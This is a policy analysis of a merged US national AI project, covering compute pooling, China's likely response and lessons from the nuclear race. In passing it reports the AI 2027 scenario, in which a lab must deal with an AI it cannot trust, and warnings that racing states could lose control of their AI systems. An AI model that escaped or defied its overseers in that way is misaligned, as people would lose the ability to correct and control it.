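Four separate labs each train a frontier model. A merged project would need only one, so it could use the spare chips to train a larger model or run experiments. Researchers often cannot tell whether a new method works until they try it at large scale, and a lab with few chips has to test on small models and guess whether the results will hold for larger ones. The labs also keep useful methods from one another. If one lab knew how to train with a fifth less compute and another had better training data, the merged project would have both.

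Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, imagined a US project that took over most of the country's AI chips and spent about $244 billion a year, the same share of national income as the Apollo program at its peak. They estimated that by the end of 2027 it could carry out a training run using around 500 times as much compute as the largest run known in mid-2025. That would be about two years ahead of the trend. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought the gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it.

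Pooling accounts for about half of that acceleration. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling, without much other help, would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring scaling forward by about a year.

Merging the labs alone might not achieve even this, because most AI chips serve other purposes. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute. They use much of it for their own products or rent it to other customers. To get those chips, the government would have to take them from ordinary businesses, a much bigger step than merging a few labs.

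#### Why three times the compute does not mean three times the speed

Suppose the largest lab has one unit of compute and a merged project starts with three. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the lab would reach three units by itself in about eight months (12 × ln 3 / ln 5 = 8.2). If the merger happened today, the project would have the compute in December 2026 that the lab would otherwise have had in August 2027.

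After that, both keep growing at the same rate:

| Time since the merger | Separate lab's compute | Merged project's compute | Project's head start | Head start if it really moved three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 8 months | 0 |
| One year | 5 | 15 | 8 months | 24 months |
| Two years | 25 | 75 | 8 months | 48 months |

The project jumps forward once and then moves at the old pace. The size of the jump depends on how fast compute is growing. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's stock of AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the largest training runs. At that rate, tripling a lab's compute moves it forward 11 months.

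Even this overstates the gain, because the table shows a head start in compute alone, and models also improve through better methods and data. An eight-month head start in compute therefore gives less than eight months of progress. OpenAI's original 2020 work on scaling laws found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls slowly as compute rises. By its formula, tripling the compute cuts the loss by about 5%.

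Extra chips could also speed up research and so widen the head start over time. But many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a team needs a four-week test to decide what to try next, three times as many chips let it try more ideas at once, but do not shorten the test to nine days. Berg and Ho note that large increases in scale require time-consuming trial runs, and suggest that this may be one reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

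The present gap between the countries offers a rough check. The United States has acquired about seven times as much compute as China. At the two growth rates above, that should give it a lead of 15 to 20 months, but Chinese models are only three to eight months behind. The American lead is therefore between one-seventh and one-half of what the growth rates suggest. If the same were true of pooled compute, pooling would add only two to seven months to the American lead, instead of Berg and Ho's year. This comparison is crude because neither country puts all its chips into its best model, but it is based on what has happened so far.

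### What a merger would cost

Pooling would also have several drawbacks that nobody has measured well. One is lost time, for which the closest precedent is Google's merger of its two AI labs in April 2023. The combined lab released its first Gemini models that December and the largest version in February 2024. Some of those months were ordinary training time, and nobody knows how fast the two labs would have moved if they had stayed separate. They also had an easier start than a national project would, because they already shared an owner and used the same chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their models on different mixtures of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so a joint project would have to rewrite a lot of software before it could use them all efficiently.

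Researchers might also leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision within a week. The episode shows how quickly a lab can come close to losing nearly all its staff, but it is weak evidence of how many would refuse to work for the government, because the dispute was about a chief executive. Some staff of a national project might stay because they would have no rival American lab to join. But a classified project would probably exclude many foreign nationals, whether or not they wanted to stay. The export directive of June 2026 had already barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the company's newest models.

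Bureaucracy would erode the lead more slowly. In their Forethought analysis, Hadshar and Davidson expect a centralized project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative, but they do not estimate by how much. If the project worked 10% more slowly than the separate labs would have, it would lose a little over a month each year, and an eight-month head start would last more than six years. If it worked 25% more slowly, the head start would last less than three years.

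Pooling also leaves fewer labs choosing their research approaches independently. Suppose progress depends on finding the right approach, and each lab has a 30% chance of choosing it. If four labs choose independently, the chance that at least one is right is 76%, compared with 30% for a single project that backs one approach. The real difference is smaller, because labs copy one another and a good director would fund several approaches. But a director can be wrong about which ones deserve funding. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI, then far smaller than Google, bet most heavily on making such models bigger.

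The largest cost of pooling could be lost investment. Berg and Ho's project would use chips that they expect private companies to buy, at an average of about $230 billion a year. Investors fund these purchases in the hope of profit, and many would stop if they expected the government to take the chips. The government would then have to spend nearly the whole Apollo-sized budget to replace them. A merger that left the companies with a profitable business would avoid much of this loss, but many of the chips would still be serving customers.

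### Aschenbrenner's case for a safe lead

In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument that a national project would make the United States safer. He expected the government to be running such a project by sometime between late 2026 and 2028. *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, a forecasting question based on the essays, describes the project as moving a few hundred core researchers to a secure location and building a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

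Aschenbrenner's case rests on the time a lead would give the United States to work on safety. If it were only two months ahead when AI began to improve itself, he argued, it would have no time to spare, but with a two-year lead it could use some of that time to make sure its systems were under control. Hadshar and Davidson accept this part of the reasoning, since a country that is further ahead has more room to slow down later.

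Pooling alone would probably not produce a two-year lead. Adding the year of scaling that Berg and Ho expect from consolidation to the present lead of three to eight months gives 15 to 20 months, before subtracting any losses. With the discount that the present gap suggests, the total is five to 15 months. Adding an Apollo-sized budget might extend the lead to between seven and 21 months with the discount, or past two years without it. That would require nearly everything to go well, including the merger itself.

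A supporter of the project could reasonably object to the discount, because Chinese labs have stayed close partly by learning from American models and published research, and a secret project would give them less to learn from. If secrecy worked, more of the American advantage in compute would turn into a lead. Aschenbrenner's case therefore depends heavily on security, and on whether a single project could keep secrets better than several labs can.

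The safety benefit of a lead also depends on the government being willing to use it for safety. Hadshar and Davidson warn that this could be politically harder if officials had created the project to beat China. A president who had merged the industry to win a race might struggle to justify a six-month pause once ahead. They also doubt that centralizing would make the United States much more likely to develop AGI first, because they expect China to speed up and try harder to steal the model weights.

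### What decides the net effect

The value of a merger depends partly on how fast compute is growing when it happens. If compute is growing fivefold a year, tripling a lab's compute gains it eight months. If growth slowed to a doubling each year because money or electricity ran short, the same tripling would gain 19 months. Pooling is therefore most valuable when the labs can no longer grow quickly by themselves, and a government that merged them during a boom would accept all the drawbacks of a merger for a smaller gain.

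The supply of new chips matters as much as the existing stock. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a centralized American project might provoke China into trying to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Since companies package nearly all advanced AI chips there, a blockade could cut off most of the new chips the project needs to grow. The United States would still have far more compute than China when the blockade began. But the table above assumes that the project's compute keeps growing as fast as a separate lab's would have. If a blockade stopped that growth, the project would lose its eight-month head start after about eight months, and would then have only as much compute as a separate lab would have had without centralization.

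To widen the American lead, the merger would also have to gain the United States more time than China could gain by pooling its own labs. China has fewer chips to pool, but if pooling multiplied the compute of its largest project by the same factor, China would gain about as many months as the United States.

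## Would the rival state consolidate in response?

If the United States merged its labs, China would probably concentrate its own AI effort in some form, provided its leaders believed an American lead could become decisive. Little public evidence suggests that they believe this now. They could concentrate the effort without nationalizing anything, because the Chinese government can already steer chips, contracts and permits toward a chosen lab.

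### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another state feel less safe, and the second state responds in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. A merged American AI project could start this process because of how it would look, how little outsiders could verify about it, and what China might lose by waiting.

The project would look like a weapons program even if its purpose were peaceful. A government would guard the weights, vet the staff and keep the research secret whether it wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists or to build cyberweapons. The best-known American proposal is also named after the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

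China would have no good way to check. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Tests of what it can do are also imprecise and often wrong. Satellite images can show how much power a data center could use, but not whether its chips are being used to develop medicines or to find ways into Chinese power grids, and the same model might be able to do both. The two governments could easily disagree about who was ahead, and by how much.

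Waiting for better information would also be risky. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine," which holds that once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best systems will improve them fastest, so its lead will keep growing. That country could then develop weapons and defenses that leave its rivals helpless, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. A government that accepts this reasoning has to act without proof, because by the time it has proof it may be unable to catch up.

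Chinese leaders could decide to merge their labs even if they thought the American project was almost certainly peaceful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they rate the harm from merging at 2, for lost talent and slower business, and the harm from permanent American dominance at 100. Merging is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of American dominance by more than two percentage points.

Rendall and colleagues argue that this could start a race that has not fully begun. They think China does not yet seem set on reaching superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. They warn that the United States might lose such a race, that it might lead to war, and that both countries might neglect safety until they lost control of their AI systems.

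The argument depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers who have never seen such a system are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and so won't worry much about waiting. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others who think that spying would make any lead short-lived. A government convinced by these arguments has less reason to merge its labs, but it could change its mind quickly if an American model visibly began speeding up AI research.

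### What a country gains by ending its internal contest

A merger might also alarm a rival because it frees resources. *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (Münster 2004), a working paper that became a 2007 article in *Economic Theory*, models people who belong to groups and have one unit of time each. They can spend it producing something, fighting members of their own group for a larger share, or helping their group fight other groups for a larger share.

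With *n* people in *G* equal groups, they divide their time as follows:

- inside contest: *aγ*(*n* − *G*)/*D*
- outside contest: *bδ*(*G* − 1)/*D*
- production: *h*/*D*

*D* is the sum of the three numerators, so the shares add up to one. The letters *a* and *b* stand for how strongly effort affects the results of the inside and outside contests, *γ* and *δ* for how much of the output each contest decides, and *h* for how strongly output responds to productive work.

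If two countries have two labs each and all five of these values are 1, *D* is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Each lab then spends half its time fighting its domestic rival, a quarter fighting the other country and a quarter producing. If both countries merge their labs, the domestic contest disappears and *D* falls to 2. Each lab's staff then spend half their time on the foreign contest, twice as much as before. The table also includes the case in which only one country merges its labs, under the same assumptions.

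| | Inside contest | Outside contest | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country merges | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| One merges: the merged country | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| One merges: the other country | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Both merge | 0% | 50% | 50% |

When only one country merges, the other country also puts more effort into the outside contest and has nothing left for production. That country can do better by merging too. The output that each lab's staff receive rises from 0.25 with no mergers to 0.33 with one and 0.5 with two. The merged country never pulls ahead in this model, because all output goes into a common pool and the rival matches its effort to claim a share.

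A fiercer foreign contest also reduces fighting at home. If *b* doubles to 2 while both countries keep separate labs, the share of their time spent on the inside contest falls from 50% to 40%, and the share spent on the outside contest rises from 25% to 40%. A belief that the AI race will have one permanent winner would have a similar effect, because effort against the foreign rival would count for more. One country's merger could make the foreign contest fiercer, which would give the other country more reason to merge, and the same could then happen in reverse.

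The example exaggerates how much effort a merger would free. In the model, fighting inside a group produces nothing, but OpenAI's efforts to beat Anthropic also improve American AI. A merger would mainly free what the labs spend on duplicate training runs, hiring away each other's staff and lobbying against each other.

Both effects also depend on a fixed supply of effort. In a second version of the model, where people can buy as much effort as they like, Münster finds that the inside and outside contests no longer affect each other. Chips are closer to the fixed case, especially in China, where export controls limit the supply, while money is closer to the second case. Münster adds that there is stronger evidence that outside threats unite a group than that united groups become more hostile.

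How a country ends its internal contest also matters. Bhattacharya and Rampal (2023), in *Contests Within and Between Groups*, study groups whose members first compete with one another and then face another group. The losers of the first round put less effort into the second because they would receive less of the prize. If the Chinese government made one lab its national champion and put the others under it, the losing labs' staff might work less hard against the Americans than they had for their own companies.

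### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed story of a country consolidating in response. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they describe much of it as guesswork. In it, the leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

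| Date in the scenario | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Has 12% of the world's AI compute and is about six months behind. The state begins merging AI research under DeepCent. | OpenBrain still competes with other American companies. |
| February 2027 | Steals the weights of OpenBrain's newest model. | The president decides against nationalization and tightens security. |
| August 2027 | Has 10% of world compute, most of it working for DeepCent, and is two months behind. | OpenBrain has 20% of world compute, and all American companies together have 70%. Officials plan for a possible merger. |
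| November 2027, in one of two endings | Is catching up while OpenBrain rebuilds its AI to be safer. | The government shuts down five trailing projects and moves most of their compute to OpenBrain, which now has 50%. |
| December 2027, in the same ending | Fears a lead it can never close, wants both sides to slow down and considers war. | Has five times DeepCent's compute and tightens export controls. |

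The Chinese companies merge in stages, at first only sharing ideas while they finish their own work. By the end of 2026 they also share model weights and divide tasks among their data centers. Nearly half of China's AI compute goes to the joint effort at the start, and more than 80% of new chips go to a single guarded site beside a nuclear power plant. The rest of the existing compute keeps running ordinary services, such as social networks' recommendation systems.

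In this story China consolidates first, because its leadership is reacting to a private American company that is pulling ahead, not to an American merger. Merging also helps the weaker country more at that point. In August 2027 American companies together have seven times as much compute as China, but the largest American project has only twice as much as the largest Chinese one, because the American chips are spread among several companies. When the US government later merges American companies, the ratio between the two largest projects rises to five to one.

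The American merger begins as a White House contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centers if the lead comes under threat. Officials carry it out only after OpenBrain has slowed down to deal with an AI it cannot trust. The heads of the other companies accept the merger in return for a place in its leadership. In the other ending, OpenBrain does not slow down and the government never moves the other companies' compute. China is three months behind and as desperate for a mutual slowdown as it is in the merger ending, but the president refuses. In this scenario, then, the speed of American progress is enough to frighten China even without a merger.

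Some of the starting conditions were close to reality. In 2026 measurements, China has about 10% of the computing power in advanced AI chips and trails by three to eight months. But the political response Kokotajlo and colleagues expected by mid-year has not visibly happened. The Chinese government knew it was behind and had the power to merge its labs, but left them separate. Outsiders would have trouble seeing an early stage in which the companies only shared research, but would much more easily notice a single site taking 80% of new chips.

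The forecasters have also changed some of their views. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his estimate of when AGI would arrive to around 2030. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rendall and colleagues list among proposals for international limits on the most advanced AI or a pause in its development.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Most public evidence suggests that the Chinese government has priorities other than AGI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services. Chinese companies are concentrating on cheaper models, wider use, and AI in robots and vehicles, partly because they lack the chips and capital to compete on scale.

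The spending figures fit this account. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. But export controls stop Chinese companies from buying many of the chips they want, so their low spending is weaker evidence of low ambition than it seems.

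Official Chinese documents give more direct evidence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the "AI Plus" program, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The new Five-Year Plan has one cautious phrase about exploring "development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These comparisons suggest a technology that raises productivity across the economy over many years. That view is close to what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, the expectation that AI will take over a great deal of work without letting one country overpower the others.

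The Chinese government has also made no concerted move to centralize compute, which according to Transformer is necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI by making models larger. This is stronger evidence than the documents, because the movement of hundreds of thousands of chips is harder to hide than a government's aims.

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a critique that Rendall and colleagues quote, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors have had money at stake. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later decided that this had been a sales pitch. Transformer's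 article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two sources are not independent.

The opposing view rests mainly on what Chinese companies want. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are aiming for AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made it the company's primary objective. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 also led to high-level meetings and new investment commitments. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* reproduces a visitor's account of meetings in Beijing in 2024, where technologists and investors were quietly confident that China would keep up in the race for AGI. The visitor also heard of national plans for data centers and domestic chips. An anecdote from unnamed people is weak evidence of government policy, but public documents are written with an audience in mind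 and may not fully reveal that policy either.

China probably has several companies that want AGI and a government that does not yet treat it as a national goal. The government could still consolidate these companies quickly, because it already has the means and they already share the ambition. Evidence about its aims in 2026 is therefore a poor predictor of what it would do after an American merger.

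### How China responded to the chip controls

A better guide is how China reacted when the United States last threatened its position in AI. In his testimony, Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China to make its own semiconductors. China had wanted its own semiconductor industry for decades, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading in all major parts of the industry by 2030. But Chan says two rounds of American action pushed the effort "into high gear". The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from having its chips made in Taiwan and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In October 2022 and again in 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports of AI chips and the tools to make them.

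Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia had held at least 90% of that market. The chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and a network of Huawei-linked factories aim to raise their combined output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. China remains far behind in total production, but its government responded to American pressure with a coordinated national effort.

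That effort did not require the state to merge the companies. Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers that the government helps fund. If China responded to an American AI project in the same way, it might choose one lab to lead, give it most of the new chips and tell the others to share their research, while keeping the companies legally separate.

The precedent has limits. The export controls took away something Chinese companies needed, so they had to find a replacement whatever they thought of American intentions. An American merger would take nothing from them directly. The chip effort is also still unfinished after years of work, although merging research teams should take less time than building factories.

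### How each country reads the other's measures

Analysts in each country already see the other's partial steps as signs of greater state control over AI. A Cairo Review essay reports that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a company's principles. American analysts often assume that China's labs are already effectively nationalized. The essay describes both views as incomplete.

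The Chinese reading of American AI as a single national effort leaves out how much the government and the labs disagree. Anthropic, for example, sued the Pentagon and won in one court. But some of the evidence for that reading is real. A former director of the National Security Agency joined OpenAI's board, and American executives have compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. The Cairo Review argues that if Chinese officials already believe the companies and the government are intertwined, they will hear such comparisons as statements of American policy.

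Even measures meant to improve safety can look hostile. According to the essay, Beijing will probably see the Fable 5 shutdown less as a dispute about safeguards than as further evidence that American labs belong to a national security system. The June directive barred all foreign nationals from the model, which gave people in China some reason to see it that way.

Americans could misread Chinese steps in the same way. According to The Cairo Review, if Beijing decided to tighten control of the labs, one of its first moves would probably be to limit overseas access to models. Such limits would not merge the labs, but American officials could take them as a sign that China had begun to treat AI as a strategic asset, just as Chinese officials could draw that conclusion about the United States from American export controls.

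How each country interprets the other's actions also affects its domestic debates. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. An American national project could weaken them further, because their opponents could cite it against any proposal to slow down.

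### Would China race anyway?

Supporters of an American race often reply that China will race whatever the United States does. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes this claim as more common than the argument that racing is worthwhile even if it provokes China. If the claim is true, a merger would do little to provoke China into racing, and delay would only give China time. If it is false, the merger could provoke China into creating the rival project that the merger's supporters want to beat.

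China's behavior so far does not fit the strong version of the claim. It has known for years that American companies are trying to build AGI, and it has not merged its labs to stop them. The US has not acted like a country in an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. If the US government merged its labs to win, it would probably stop such sales, so Chinese leaders would face a merger and a tighter chip supply at the same time.

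In their Forethought analysis, Hadshar and Davidson leave open whether a single Western project would increase or reduce racing between the US and China, because it could both lengthen the American lead and speed China up. The chip controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term, but Chan warns that they may speed up China's chip industry over the longer term. An American merger could likewise lengthen the lead for a year or two while giving China a reason to build a larger, more centralized effort than it has now.

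## What did the state-run race for nuclear weapons produce?

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a government merging a whole field of research to beat a rival. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with one until the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. About four decades of bipolarity followed.

### The Manhattan Project

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all started projects. The American project was poorly run for three years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that British scientists sent the Americans their best work in 1941, but the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it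 to his own scientists.

The Manhattan Project got top priority for supplies in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge. The government spent about $1.8 billion on it over the next three years, more than 100 times as much as in the previous three. Spending peaked in 1944 at 0.4% of GDP, and the project employed about 125,000 people that June. Even so, the bomb cost only as much as nine days of American war spending.

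Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, took 60% of the budget, and a plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, took another 20%. Scientific work accounted for about 8%. Scientists were harder to find than money, and the project recruited between 6,000 and 10,000 of them, including refugees from Hitler.

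Groves paid for nearly all the plausible approaches to building a bomb at once. His teams developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb, tried several ways of separating uranium, and had both bombs ready for use within three days of each other. German scientists, by contrast, measured graphite incorrectly, ruled it out as a reactor material and never discovered the error. British scientists made the same mistake, but the Americans told them about it.

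The Manhattan Project's founders feared a German bomb above all. Germany never came close to building one, and Ord is surprised that the Allies did so little to spy on the German program before 1944. The United States therefore won a race in which Germany barely competed, and the country that reacted was the Soviet Union.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union had an official nuclear program from 1939 but gave it low priority after Germany invaded in 1941. American secrecy helped revive it, because Soviet physicists noticed that prominent American physicists had stopped publishing and guessed why. In 1943 the program still had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The all-out effort began after the bombing of Hiroshima. Two weeks later, on August 20, 1945, Stalin's government put the project under a special committee led by his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria.

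Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project for years but responded only on a small scale until he had proof that the bomb worked, when he ordered an all-out effort. The war explains part of the delay, since the Soviet Union had few resources to spare in 1943. But the sequence suggests that China's strongest reaction to a merged American AI project might come some time after the merger, when China first sees what the project can do.

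Spies helped the Soviet scientists a great deal. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the British research in September 1941. In 1943 Moscow learned that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Soviet physicists had concluded that ordinary uranium would not work, because they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and other material. Once they knew it could be done, they found the right arrangement almost immediately. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

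Ord reports the usual estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building the bomb, and the historian William Burr (2009) gives nearly the same figure. According to the head of the Soviet program, uranium captured in Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about another year.

But the Soviet Union still had to build the factories while recovering from invasion. Even with a bomb to copy, it took 46 months to get from Fuchs's description to its first test, compared with 34 months from Groves's appointment to the first American test.

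### The forecasts and the lags

The United States exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union exploded its first in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949. The lag was 49 months, much shorter than most American officials had expected. Groves predicted 20 years and President Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it, according to War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake*. The shortest postwar guesses, published and secret, were two years, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports, so a few people expected the Soviet bomb sooner than it came.

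The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. Its analysts had little information from inside the Soviet Union and reasoned from American, British and Canadian experience. They repeated the 1953 date on September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and more than two weeks after an American plane picked up radioactive dust from the test. According to Steury's *Dissecting Soviet Analysis, 1946-50*, the missed forecast was the main charge against the CIA's estimates office when the agency broke it up in 1950.

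American leaders expected to be alone with the bomb for about eight years, but their monopoly lasted four. Spying explains only part of the CIA's nearly four-year error, since the stolen documents saved the Soviets one or two years.

The lag was shorter for the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1953, nine months later according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. But the Soviet device got most of its power from ordinary fission. The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955, three years after the American one.

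By then each side was reacting to the other. Burr writes that Stalin had wanted to keep the 1949 test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up. After Truman announced it, American officials drafted NSC 68, a policy paper calling for a huge military buildup. The US stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to NNSA, the agency that maintains them.

### Why the monopoly did not become dominance

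The United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. The main official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists higher numbers but shows the same pattern.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
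| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 549 |

American planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Official figures show that the United States passed that number in 1951, two years after its monopoly ended. If the Soviet Union had not built a bomb until mid-1953, as the CIA expected, the United States would have had around two years with enough bombs and no nuclear opponent. Its four-year lead was too short because it took about six years to turn the invention into a usable force.

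Using the bombs was also difficult. Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012) reports that in April 1947 the arsenal consisted of 13 unassembled bombs, and that few people knew how to put one together. In a test at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, a practiced crew in perfect weather missed a battleship that the Navy had painted red, and the ship stayed afloat. Secrecy made the bombs even harder to use, because Groves told the airmen who would have to drop them little about a weapon that Soviet spies knew in detail.

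The Soviet army was the other obstacle. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, May 1949), a committee of American officers studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet urban areas, mainly with atomic bombs. The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but concluded that it would not force a surrender and would make most of the population more willing to fight. Soviet troops could still advance quickly into Western Europe, although fuel shortages would slow them later. By attacking, the United States could therefore have lost the allies it was trying to protect.

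Some prominent people still wanted to use the monopoly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. Truman did neither. Even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, he supplied the city by air. It is hard to know how much of this was due to restraint. The United States had only 50 bombs and the Soviet army was in Germany, so a president with no scruples might have made the same choice.

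### Allies and the Baruch Plan

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt had promised Churchill that the collaboration would continue after the war. Most members of Congress didn't know about the promise, and in August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut off British access to American nuclear work. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952. The test drew on Britain's wartime part in the American project (Shulman 2011). Britain might have wanted its own bomb anyway, but the Act removed the main alternative. An American AI project would immediately raise a similar question about British access, because Google DeepMind does much of its work in London.

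In June 1946 the United States also offered to give up its monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan, named after the American delegate who presented it to the United Nations, an international agency would control uranium mining and nuclear technology. No great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would hand over its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first. Bostrom adds that Stalin expected the Americans and their allies to outvote him. The American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll began about two weeks after Baruch's speech, which probably made agreement harder, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

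The physicist Niels Bohr had proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, but Churchill refused. Ord thinks little would have been lost by trying, because Soviet spies already had access to the technology, but he is unsure whether the proposal would have prevented an arms race.

### Other technology races

Bostrom compares the bomb with five other technologies that the superpowers considered strategically important:

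| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
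| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. The six lags average about 26 months, but three are four months or less and the other three are three years or more. The short lags all involve large rockets, which both countries were already developing when the first one succeeded. American and Chinese AI labs are in much the same position, and their gap of three to eight months is closer to the rocket cases than to the first atomic bomb.

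The table contains only races that the second country finished. The Soviet Union tried to land people on the Moon and gave up, so including that race would add a lag that never ended. Six hand-picked cases cannot show how often the second country gives up.

Followers also tend to pay less. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* observes that many countries later started, or nearly started, bomb programs at a much lower cost than the Manhattan Project. One reason is better methods. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States built centrifuges that separated uranium about 50 times as efficiently as the wartime plants.

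### How far AI resembles the bomb

Stolen bomb designs were of little use without uranium plants, which took years to build, whereas stolen model weights work as soon as someone loads them onto enough chips. A merged AI project might therefore lose its lead to theft far more quickly than the Manhattan Project did. Chips are more like the plants, since a country cannot copy them from a file. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, yet the Soviet Union made do with captured stocks and poorer ore. China is trying to make do with weaker domestic chips, though advanced chips are much harder to replace than ore.

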